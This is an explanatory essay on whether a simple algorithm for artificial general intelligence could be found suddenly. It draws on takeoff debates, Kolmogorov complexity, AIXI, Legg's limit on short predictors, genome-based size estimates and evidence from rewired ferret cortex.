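# Whether a simple algorithm for artificial general intelligence could be discovered suddenly

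## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. Researchers disagree about what separates existing systems from AGI, including whether a sudden discovery could produce it. Some think nothing now known rules this out, because general intelligence may depend on a simple learning procedure that nobody has written down yet and that someone could find with little warning. Others think AGI requires an understanding of cognition that science does not have and will not have for a long time.

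Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) presents the strong version of the case for a sudden breakthrough. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human brain has it and present-day AI does not, and that somebody will eventually work it out. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company, makes a milder case. It points out that animals learn continuously and from far less data than current AI needs. Given such differences, it would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained, though it admits that it is unclear how to look for one.

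The opposing view is older. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a heated debate in the 1980s between AI enthusiasts and people who thought AI was impossible. When asked for his opinion, the mathematician Jack Schwartz said that some of the developments under debate "may lie one hundred Nobel prizes away". A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing".

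The two views are compatible. A breakthrough can be possible even if the understanding it requires is far off, which affects only when it will probably come. Nielsen comes close to holding both views. He leans towards believing that a simple algorithm exists, but he doubts that anyone will ever find one shorter than a thousand lines of code and thinks the field still needs many new ideas. People disagree only when they attach probabilities and dates to the breakthrough, and discussing those requires some vocabulary.

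### Algorithms, models and computing power

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system improves from data or experience. Running it produces a trained model, which usually consists of billions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the algorithm line by line, but they don't write the weights, which start out random. The program then repeats a short cycle in which the model makes a prediction and the program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. After enough repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned, in a form that people find very hard to read.

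A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable connections, that developers first train to predict text and then adjust by further training. Today's leading AI systems are built on LLMs. As of December 2026, AI can do mathematics at the research frontier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, and near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. Human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so whether such systems count as AGI depends on how one defines AGI.

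The algorithm behind such a system can be short. *nanoGPT*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training and adjusting medium-sized language models, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, one that defines the network and one that trains it. In about four days on eight data-centre chips, this code reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with 124 million weights. The number of weights depends on a few settings. In a network of this type with *L* layers of width *d*, the layers hold roughly 12 × *L* × *d*² weights. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768, which gives about 85 million, and a table with one row for each item in the vocabulary supplies most of the rest. With 48 layers of width 1,600, the same definition yields about 1.5 billion weights, and with 96 layers of width 12,288 it yields about 174 billion. Training at that size takes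 much more engineering to spread the work over thousands of chips, but the learning procedure stays the same.

Karpathy's later script, *microgpt*, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines without outside software libraries. He says of what it leaves out, "Everything else is just efficiency". A usable product needs more code, but not vastly more. His *nanochat* project is a complete chatbot in about 8,000 lines, which a user can train for as little as $100 (Willison, 2025).

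The example shows that a very short program can produce an enormously complicated trained model, so the common objection that a mind is too complex to come from a short algorithm is weak. Such programs can still be hard to find. Karpathy's 200 lines condense decades of work by many people, and he spent about ten years paring them down. The lines also do little without a large body of text to learn from and the machinery to process it, and "just efficiency" includes everything that separates a toy from a working LLM.

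Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures part of that difference. The chips in the *nanoGPT* example can each perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps a third of that. Eight of them running for four days therefore perform roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, a thousand times as many, and that buying that much compute in 2025 would cost about $200,000. Estimates of what the brain computes are very uncertain, but they matter because thousands of organisations could afford to use a newly discovered algorithm immediately if it needed no more compute than a brain. If it needed a million times more, it might not be put into practice for decades. Byrnes expects it to need very little,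 something like one consumer graphics chip, even for training from scratch.

### Four claims in one

Call a compact learning algorithm that would yield general intelligence, given enough computing power and experience, a core algorithm. The prediction that someone will stumble on AGI then combines four claims:

1. A simple core algorithm exists.
2. It is not already in use.
3. Someone could find it within a given period.
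4. Finding it would cause a large jump in what AI can do.

The order of the claims matters because each can be true while the next is false. If intelligence is a large collection of different mechanisms with no core algorithm, then AGI has to come from many accumulated discoveries rather than a single one.

If a core algorithm does exist, it may be the one that already trains LLMs. A critic of Byrnes on LessWrong argued roughly this, quoting the researcher Beren Millidge's judgement that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, the remaining work is mostly scale and engineering, and there is no hidden algorithm to discover. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), disagrees. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.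 On that view, the core could already be partly in use.

An algorithm that exists and that nobody uses may still be too hard to discover, and Schwartz's hundred Nobel prizes refer to this difficulty. The claim that someone could find it is indefinite unless it specifies a period. A person might think discovery very unlikely by 2030 and close to certain by 2100. Byrnes estimates "probably 5–25 years" for AGI but adds that nobody really knows.

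Finally, someone might find the algorithm soon, but it might have little effect. Its first versions might perform worse than the LLMs available at the time, or those LLMs might already do most of what it makes possible. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks that once a new approach does anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of further research will produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially all intellectual work.

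The probability of the whole package is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Small differences at each step therefore compound. For illustration, someone who gives every factor 0.9 arrives at 0.66, while someone who gives every factor 0.6 arrives at 0.13, though the two might sound alike in conversation. The factors are conditional because the claims are not independent. For instance, evidence that LLMs lack something essential may change one's view of how hard the missing piece is to find. The product also excludes other ways AGI could arrive suddenly, such as LLMs crossing some threshold as developers enlarge them, or a research group assembling a long and ugly algorithm that works.

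### Discovery, jump and fast growth

People use "sudden" for several different events. A sudden discovery is a change in what somebody knows, which happens when a researcher, or an AI system doing research, finds an idea that others did not expect. A discontinuity is a change in performance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest, and measures its size in years of earlier progress. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one appeared 500 points above the last, that advance would equal ten years of earlier progress.

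Growth can also be very fast without any discontinuity. A quantity that doubles every year gains more in its tenth year than in the previous nine together, yet it stays on the same trend. Someone who plotted the first few years could have predicted the tenth.

A discovery need not produce a jump in performance. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, in 2017. It beat earlier machine-translation systems by a modest margin, and its larger effects took years and a great deal of computing power to appear. The atomic bomb was a jump without a sudden discovery. It released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives, but physicists had worked towards it for years and knew roughly what to expect from the 1945 test. The bomb still shocked nearly everyone outside the project. A breakthrough that a laboratory keeps secret can likewise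 look sudden to the public even if the laboratory worked towards it steadily for years.

These differences determine how much warning people get. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that gradual progress would leave time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to win government support, whereas a sudden leap would come with little warning. With fast continuous growth, people could see the trend but may not have enough time to act on it if the doubling time is a few months.

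### Jumps to AGI and jumps from AGI

Ben Garfinkel's 2020 report *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* separates two hypotheses that earlier writers had often conflated. The first, sudden emergence, is a discontinuity *to* AGI, which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* summarises as a long run of mostly inconsequential AI systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. The second, explosive aftermath, is a discontinuity *from* AGI, in which AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which they mean.

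Garfinkel explained the difference at more length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris. He thought that classic writing on AI risk tended to presume a "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for some time of narrow systems that do not change the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person along most dimensions. Garfinkel complained that writers had argued extensively over the separate question of whether that system would go on to become radically smarter, while taking the initial jump for granted.

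His main alternative was "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already outperforms people at most things, and many other very capable systems exist. He also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's suggestion that specialised systems might do most of the work and very general ones might never play a large part. Both alternatives rest on the idea that generality comes in degrees. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also describes general intelligence as a continuum. If so, there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives, and anyone who expects it to emerge suddenly has to show that generality would increase steeply at some point.

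Either hypothesis can hold without the other. AI might improve smoothly until it can do most AI research, then speed up its own development enormously. Or a human-like system might appear suddenly but be so expensive to run, or so hard to improve, that little further progress follows for years. A new core algorithm could contribute to the arrival of AGI or to faster progress afterward. Genewein lists four paths from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, paradigm shifts (changes in the basic learning approach), AI that improves itself, and better coordination between AI agents. A paradigm shift at that stage could cause a sudden jump to superintelligence, though it would come too late to cause a jump to AGI.

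Byrnes's scenario combines the two. He thinks a single training run could take a new approach past both the point where it becomes clearly relevant to AGI and the point of superintelligence, perhaps within the same week, and that this would not require the AI to improve itself. But his starting point differs from the one Garfinkel described in 2020. The systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis are consequential, so a brain in a box can no longer arrive in a world with only minor AI applications. One obscure line of research could still leap from useless to superhuman while LLMs keep improving beside it. That leap would be immense compared with the approach's own past performance, but its size compared with the best AI of any kind would depend on how far LLMs had got by then.

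## What it would mean for an algorithm of intelligence to be simple

The claim that a simple core algorithm exists has at least four meanings, because "simple" can mean short to write down, easy to understand, easy to find or needing little compute to run. People often switch between these meanings. The Issawiki entry *Secret sauce for intelligence*, for instance, lists shortness and understandability as two framings of one disagreement, but raises the question of whether they are the same.

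A program that plays perfect chess can be short and easy to understand, yet require far too much computation to run. A page of code can try every move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then pick the move with the best guaranteed result. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that optimal chess becomes trivial with unlimited computing power. But there are something like 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no computer will ever finish. A telephone directory, by contrast, takes almost no computation to use, but no short rule generates its entries.

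Short programs can also be very hard to understand. A Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer, fits in a table of ten entries if it has five internal states and two symbols, yet mathematicians did not work out which machines of that size eventually stop until 2024. Length and readability also don't determine how hard something is to find. Developers routinely find the weights of a language model by running a training program, although the weights are neither short nor readable. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line and is easy to use, but nobody can find it by guessing.

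### How hard a short program is to find

A blind search generates every possible program of a given length and tests each one. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ programs *n* bits long. A computer that tests a billion programs per second would take about 18 minutes to test all the 40-bit programs, 38 million years for the 80-bit programs, and nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe for the 100-bit programs. Useful learning algorithms are much longer than 100 bits. Karpathy's 200-line script has about 8,000 characters, assuming 40 per line. Even if it were compressed to one bit per character, there would be 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs of the same length, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

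Researchers don't search blindly like this. They need to find only one of the many programs that do the same job, and half-right ideas often work a little, which helps them decide where to look next. Suppose an 80-bit program consists of eight 10-bit parts, each of which helps somewhat by itself. A search that fixes one part at a time needs at most 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 tests, while a blind search might need 10²⁴. How easy a core algorithm is to find therefore depends heavily on whether its parts work without the rest. If they only work together, the algorithm will be hard to find, and there will be little warning before someone finds it.

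The time a program takes to run also affects how hard it is to find. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length *l* a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the search's time limit as 2ˡ × *t*, where *t* is the time the best program takes to run plus the time needed to verify its answer. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore raises the limit as much as doubling *t* does. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that the factor 2ˡ limits the method's usefulness, and that the method suits problems whose solutions are quick to check.

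Testing a candidate algorithm for general intelligence is slow, because someone has to train it before anyone can see what it does. If each test took as much computation as training the small GPT-2, then finding a program only 40 bits long could take 3 × 10³² operations, very roughly what a billion human brains compute in their lifetimes.

### Description length

The exact measure of shortness is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object *x*, written *K*(*x*). A million alternating 0s and 1s have a tiny description length because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, since no rule compresses them. The first million digits of π look as random as the coin flips, but a short program computes them.

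A trained model's weights may fill many gigabytes, but like the digits of π, they can be regenerated, in this case by anyone who has the training code, the data and the random starting values. The model's description length therefore cannot exceed the combined length of those three things, most of which is data.

Description length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters for a very long object, but it can matter a great deal for a short algorithm, because a language with a built-in command for training a neural network makes the same method look much shorter. There is also no general procedure for computing *K*(*x*). A program that performs a task sets an upper limit on the task's description length, but its writer usually cannot prove that no shorter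 program would work.

### An ideal agent in one line

Hutter used these ideas to define an agent, called AIXI, that would act as well as possible in an unknown world. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the definition in one line. The braces below hold whatever each operation ranges over:

aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

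- *k* is the current step and *m* the last step of the agent's life. At each step the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number.
- *q* is a program that might describe how the world responds to actions. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The last sum includes only those programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question, including all those the agent has already received.
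- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler worlds count for more.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ{or} averages over what the world might do next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent and the world take turns. The arg max at the front returns the action that comes out best.

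Suppose the agent has one step left and can pull a lever or wait. Only two programs fit its past. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the lever, while the other is 13 bits long and predicts a reward of 0. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the lever's expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89. If both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for waiting, AIXI pulls the lever. If more steps remained and the lever gave no reward, that result would contradict the 10-bit program, which would drop out of the sum. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

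Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by this definition, though *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, explains that other agents can beat it in particular environments.

AIXI is short, and a patient reader can understand it, but no computer can run it. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, and no procedure can tell in general which of them will eventually produce the required output and which will run forever. A computer can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can know when it has settled. Hutter therefore calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that computable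 agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but it gives no upper limit on the computation they would need.

The definition also leaves open the choice of the computer *U*, or equivalently the language used to measure program length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a bad choice that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed. It gives so much weight to worlds where any departure from some arbitrary routine brings zero reward forever that the agent never tries anything else. The fixed difference in program length between languages is harmless for very long objects, but here it can determine whether an agent is ideal or useless.

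### What computable versions cost

Hutter also constructed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps for each action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before starting, AIXI*tl* checks every mathematical proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their expected reward. Then, at every step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

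Measured by these promises, the resulting agent does at least as well as any program that is within the limits and can be proved reliable. It is also extremely short, because it needs only some fixed instructions and three numbers, the limits on program length (*l*), running time (*t*) and proof length. But each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps. For programs of just 100 bits, that is 10³⁰ times as many steps as running one of them. Hutter calls the factor of 2ˡ unreasonably large. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer.

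The definition of a core algorithm sets no limit on computing power, so AIXI*tl*, published more than twenty years ago, comes close to qualifying as one. The claim that a simple core algorithm exists is therefore interesting only with a limit on computing power, such as what a brain uses or what a large company can buy.

Approximations that run on ordinary computers give up most of AIXI's generality. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes the best-known one. The agent combines simple models that predict the next bit from at most the last 96, rather than considering all programs, and it samples some hundreds or thousands of possible futures rather than planning exhaustively. Without being given the rules of any game, it learned near-optimal tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, after half a million steps of experience and with about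 four seconds of computation per move. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, took five million steps. In a version of Pacman where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

The tests have changed little since. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved that an agent can behave almost optimally by predicting its own future rewards, without modelling the world. They tested a computable version on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4 × 4 grid, and it outperformed the older program given the same computing time. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine. They suggest that training a very large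 model to predict text may be a rough but computationally feasible approximation of the same ideal, but acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of progress in modern AI.

### Legg's limit on short predictors

AIXI's ability to learn comes from an older theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, which is also short and impossible to compute. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable method is both nearly as short and nearly as general.

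His setting is generous. A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to *n* bits must itself have a description length of about *n* bits or more. The proof has four steps:

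1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence against it. Ask *p* for its guess, write down the opposite bit, and repeat.
2. Observe that *p* gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
3. Observe that the sequence has a short description, namely *p* itself plus a few fixed instructions to run it and flip its answers. If those instructions take *c* bits, the description length of the sequence is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*.
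4. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence up to *n* bits. It cannot learn this one, so this one must be longer than *n* bits. Hence *K*(*p*) + *c* is greater than *n*, and *K*(*p*) is greater than *n* − *c*.

For example, suppose *p* guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. At the start there is a tie, so *p* guesses 0 and the construction writes 1. Now 1 is more common, so *p* guesses 1 and the construction writes 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that *p* gets wrong at every step. A programmer can add a rule for alternating bits, but that makes the predictor longer, and the same construction then produces a new sequence that it gets wrong. If the construction needs 50 bits of instructions beyond the predictor itself, a predictor that learns every sequence a program of up to 10,000 bits can generate must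 be at least 9,950 bits long. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough, so the limit is nearly exact.

His second result is that, for any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of power beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor is that powerful, even though such predictors exist. If there were a proof that some predictor learns everything up to a million bits, a program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the axioms, some instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, so it might be a few thousand bits long. But the shortest description of any predictor it printed would be about a million bits long, so a program of a few thousand bits could not print it, and the proof cannot exist. Legg estimated that for reasonable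 choices of axioms and computer the limit is somewhere around 1,000 bits. He concluded that, beyond some point, people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

### From all computable sequences to one world

Legg's theorem does not rule out a short algorithm for general intelligence, though it may appear to. It applies to predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to some description length, which AGI does not need to do. People cannot predict the output of a good encryption program, even though the program is short and runs quickly, and we still consider them generally intelligent.

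The most important qualification comes from Legg's own paper, which describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those that match what it has seen, and uses the first of these to predict the next bit. The construction from the proof still produces a sequence that this predictor fails to learn, but that sequence takes far too long to compute to belong to the class. Legg therefore calls the sequences that require long predictors "practically impossible to compute", and it is hard to see how an agent would ever encounter one.

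That removes the obstacle to a short algorithm but not to a fast one. After only 50 bits, this predictor is performing about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. Legg also notes that his theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Any practical predictor will therefore fail on some sequences generated by programs about as short and fast as the predictor itself. Whether such sequences matter depends on what the world is like, which the theorem doesn't address. Legg thought the useful next step would be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors and study how fast a predictor learns, which he expected to be a much harder problem.

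The no free lunch theorems, a similar worst-case result in machine learning, imply that no algorithm does well on all problems without strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues in response that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data with a short description. If so, one general learner can work well in practice. Genewein and colleagues report the corresponding criticism of AIXI, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. This criticism weakens both Hutter's definition as evidence that a short algorithm would do well in the actual world with a reasonable amount of computation, and Legg's theorem as evidence that it would do badly.

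A short learner can also become complex by learning. Legg measures the predictor's complexity before the sequence begins. More data from the sequence would not help, since the proof already allows an unlimited amount. But someone can first train a short program on a large library and then treat the trained model as the predictor. The model's description length includes whatever it absorbed from the library, so the theorem allows it to learn far more than the untrained program could. The theorem therefore limits what a short algorithm can do with no experience beyond the sequence, but a core algorithm would presumably have plenty of other experience.

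### Estimates in lines of code

Theory does not settle how long a computationally feasible algorithm for general intelligence would have to be, so people have guessed. Nielsen doubts that a thousand lines would be enough, but he offers no calculation. His broader optimism about a simple algorithm in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* rests partly on the history of science, in which a single law of gravitation turned out to explain the motions of planets, comets and tides, and partly on the limited information in the human genome. He recommends acting as though a very short program exists, because people who look for one may learn enough to write a longer one that works. He contrasts his view with that of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote of intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". If Minsky was right that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms, a program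 for it would have to describe each of them.

John Carmack, who programmed several pioneering video games and founded a company to work on AGI, gave a higher figure in a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*. He expects AGI to take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. For comparison, he put the Chrome browser at 20 to 30 million lines.

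Carmack gave two reasons for expecting a short program. First, he estimated that the brain's share of human DNA is only about 40 megabytes. At 40 characters a line, that would allow a million lines of code, far more than he expects, and he lowers the figure partly by supposing that DNA is not tightly coded. Second, the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold is only thousands of lines long. But those systems are not AGI, so their length is a guide only if whatever they lack is about as compact as what they have. He also leaves out the large software frameworks that such code depends on, which is the problem of choosing a language again.

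Even a correct line count would be a poor measure of how hard the program is to find, because some lines are routine and others took decades to think of. Carmack said it felt as though AI was "a half-dozen more insights away" from matching biological agents. He based that on how simple the ideas behind the previous decade's progress had turned out to be.

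## What the human brain shows about the existence of a simple algorithm

Nielsen and Carmack both turned to human DNA for an idea of how long a program for general intelligence would have to be. The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees is generally intelligent, and DNA is the closest thing it has to source code. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
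2. A person's genes supply whatever part of that intelligence the person does not learn.
3. The genes hold little information.

If all three premises are true, the innate part of general intelligence is compact, a conclusion that doesn't require knowing how the brain works. Many people who expect a sudden discovery add a fourth premise, that the innate part is mostly one learning procedure, which the brain applies to nearly everything. This premise would make the algorithm simple, whereas the first three only limit its length.

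### Culture and the intelligence of a single brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these resembles a task on the African savannah. Evolution cannot have produced a mechanism specifically for rocket engineering, so people must do it with something more general.

One objection is that no single brain did any of this. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and a person who grew up without language or teaching would invent very little. Perhaps humans succeed because they accumulate discoveries and pass them on. In that case, we might be only modestly better than chimpanzees at imitation or language, rather than much better at learning in general.

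The reply is that copies of one brain design produced all of human culture, so the design is enough, given many copies and a long time. The objection therefore leaves the first premise standing but raises the estimate of how much computation is needed. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At the earlier rough estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations per lifetime, all human thought adds up to about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, far more than any training run. A new AI system would not have to repeat that work, because it could learn from existing culture, as children do.

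Byrnes (2026) further argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that an algorithm that can invent quantum mechanics has to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He cannot see how an extremely complicated one could do it. This step is weaker, because twenty fairly general mechanisms working together might also invent quantum mechanics, and we cannot infer from the breadth of human achievement whether there are twenty or one.

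### What genes leave to the cell and the womb

A genome needs a working egg cell, a womb, food and a stimulating childhood to build a brain. If these supply part of the design, the whole design could be larger than the genome.

The usual answer is that genes also specify the cell's machinery and the mother's body, so counting these separately would count the same information twice. Chemical marks on the DNA, which cells can also pass on, probably hold far less design information than the DNA itself. This answers the worry about a second hidden blueprint, but the length of a description also depends on its language, and the genome's language is the chemistry of cells. A gene only has to list a protein's components, because physics folds the protein into shape. A program that grew a simulated brain from a simulated genome would have to include that physics too.

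An AI developer would not need to grow neurons and would need only the procedure that the finished neurons carry out. That procedure is probably much shorter than the instructions for growing them, though nobody has proved this. Even a compact genome could be hard to read, because evolution did not select for tidy instructions.

### Nielsen's figures

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the most explicit calculation. Nielsen starts from a 2007 comparison in which human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of some 3 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Each base pair has four possible values, so it takes two bits to record, and the differences amount to about 250 million bits. Nobody knows how many of these bits concern the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million.

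He compares that with the information in the brain's wiring. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Describing each one with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, around half a billion times the genetic figure.

| What the information describes | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human–chimpanzee difference | 125 million | 16 megabytes |
| The whole human–chimpanzee difference | 250 million | 31 megabytes |
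| The whole human genome | 6 billion | 750 megabytes |
| The wiring of one adult brain | 70 quadrillion | 9 million gigabytes |

Genes therefore cannot specify a person's neural connections one by one. They could still encode rules that determine much of the wiring, as a short program determines every digit of π, but such rules produce regular wiring, and some of the brain's wiring appears to be random in detail. Byrnes gives the example of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. The whole genome contains only about an eighth of a bit for each of them. In fruit flies, similar cells connect differently even in genetically identical animals. The animal has to learn any useful information that such connections come to carry.

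So the innate part is small compared with the adult brain, but it may still be large by the standards of software. Nielsen's 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. They take up about 16 megabytes, which would be about 390,000 lines of program text at one byte per character and 40 characters per line. That is 390 times the length of the thousand-line program that Nielsen doubts anyone will find, and at least several times Carmack's "few tens of thousands". Nielsen calls the amount "on a human scale", meaning that a group of specialists might understand it together. He also thinks that most of it may be fine-tuning. The calculation is compatible with that but isn't evidence for it, because it gives only an upper limit.

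The figure is not quite an upper limit either, because two bits record what each differing base pair is but not where in the genome it lies. If the differences were scattered at random, recording their positions would take up to another 750 million bits. They often come in runs, so fewer bits are needed. Much of the difference probably has no effect, which lowers the estimate.

### What humans share with chimpanzees

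A bigger problem is that Nielsen counts only the difference from chimpanzees. A software update can be short because the program it modifies is already installed. Similarly, 125 million bits might turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, but nobody has a program for the chimpanzee's brain to start from, so someone building a mind from nothing needs the shared part as well. Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species have in common, but he guesses otherwise, he says, out of sympathy with "conventional human chauvinism" and for lack of a better argument.

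Without that guess, the safe figure is the whole genome, whose 750 megabytes would fill about 19 million lines of code. That is close to Carmack's estimate of the length of the Chrome browser, which is not a simple program.

Believers in a simple core also argue that evolution had little time to produce what is distinctive about human intelligence. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 5 million years ago, which is about 200,000 generations at 25 years each. Natural selection could hardly have built many intricate new mechanisms in that time, so it probably enlarged and adjusted existing ones. This is good evidence that human intelligence does not consist of many *new* parts. But the old parts had hundreds of millions of years to accumulate, and the short time since the split doesn't tell us how many there are. If culture explains much of the gap between the species, the biological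 changes since the split may also have been smaller than the difference in achievements suggests.

### The case for one procedure in the cortex

The fourth premise concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which adults use for seeing, hearing, moving, speaking and planning. If every part of the cortex runs the same learning procedure, the genes have to describe that procedure only once, which would bring the length down much further.

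The idea goes back to the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that vertically stacked neurons responded to similar stimuli. He called such a stack a column, and later proposed that columns perform the same computation everywhere in the cortex. An area's function would then depend on what it is connected to.

Work on ferrets provides the best-known evidence. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an experiment that routed signals from the eyes into cortex that normally processes sound. One day after the ferrets were born, the researchers cut the usual inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory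 thalamus. The researchers left its path to the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input. They examined it when the ferrets were adults.

In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches form an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but its patches were larger and less regular. Pinwheel centres, the points around which the preferred angles rotate, were about a quarter as dense, at 1.1 per square millimetre against 4.5. Connections within the area fell between the normal auditory and visual patterns. The maps came from four rewired animals and three normal ones. In two normal control ferrets, images produced no response in the auditory cortex.

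The same laboratory also tested whether the animals could use this input. Rewired ferrets trained to respond differently to light and sound gave the response for light when shown a light, even when only the auditory cortex could detect it. They could also distinguish gratings of different fineness, though less sharply than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light.

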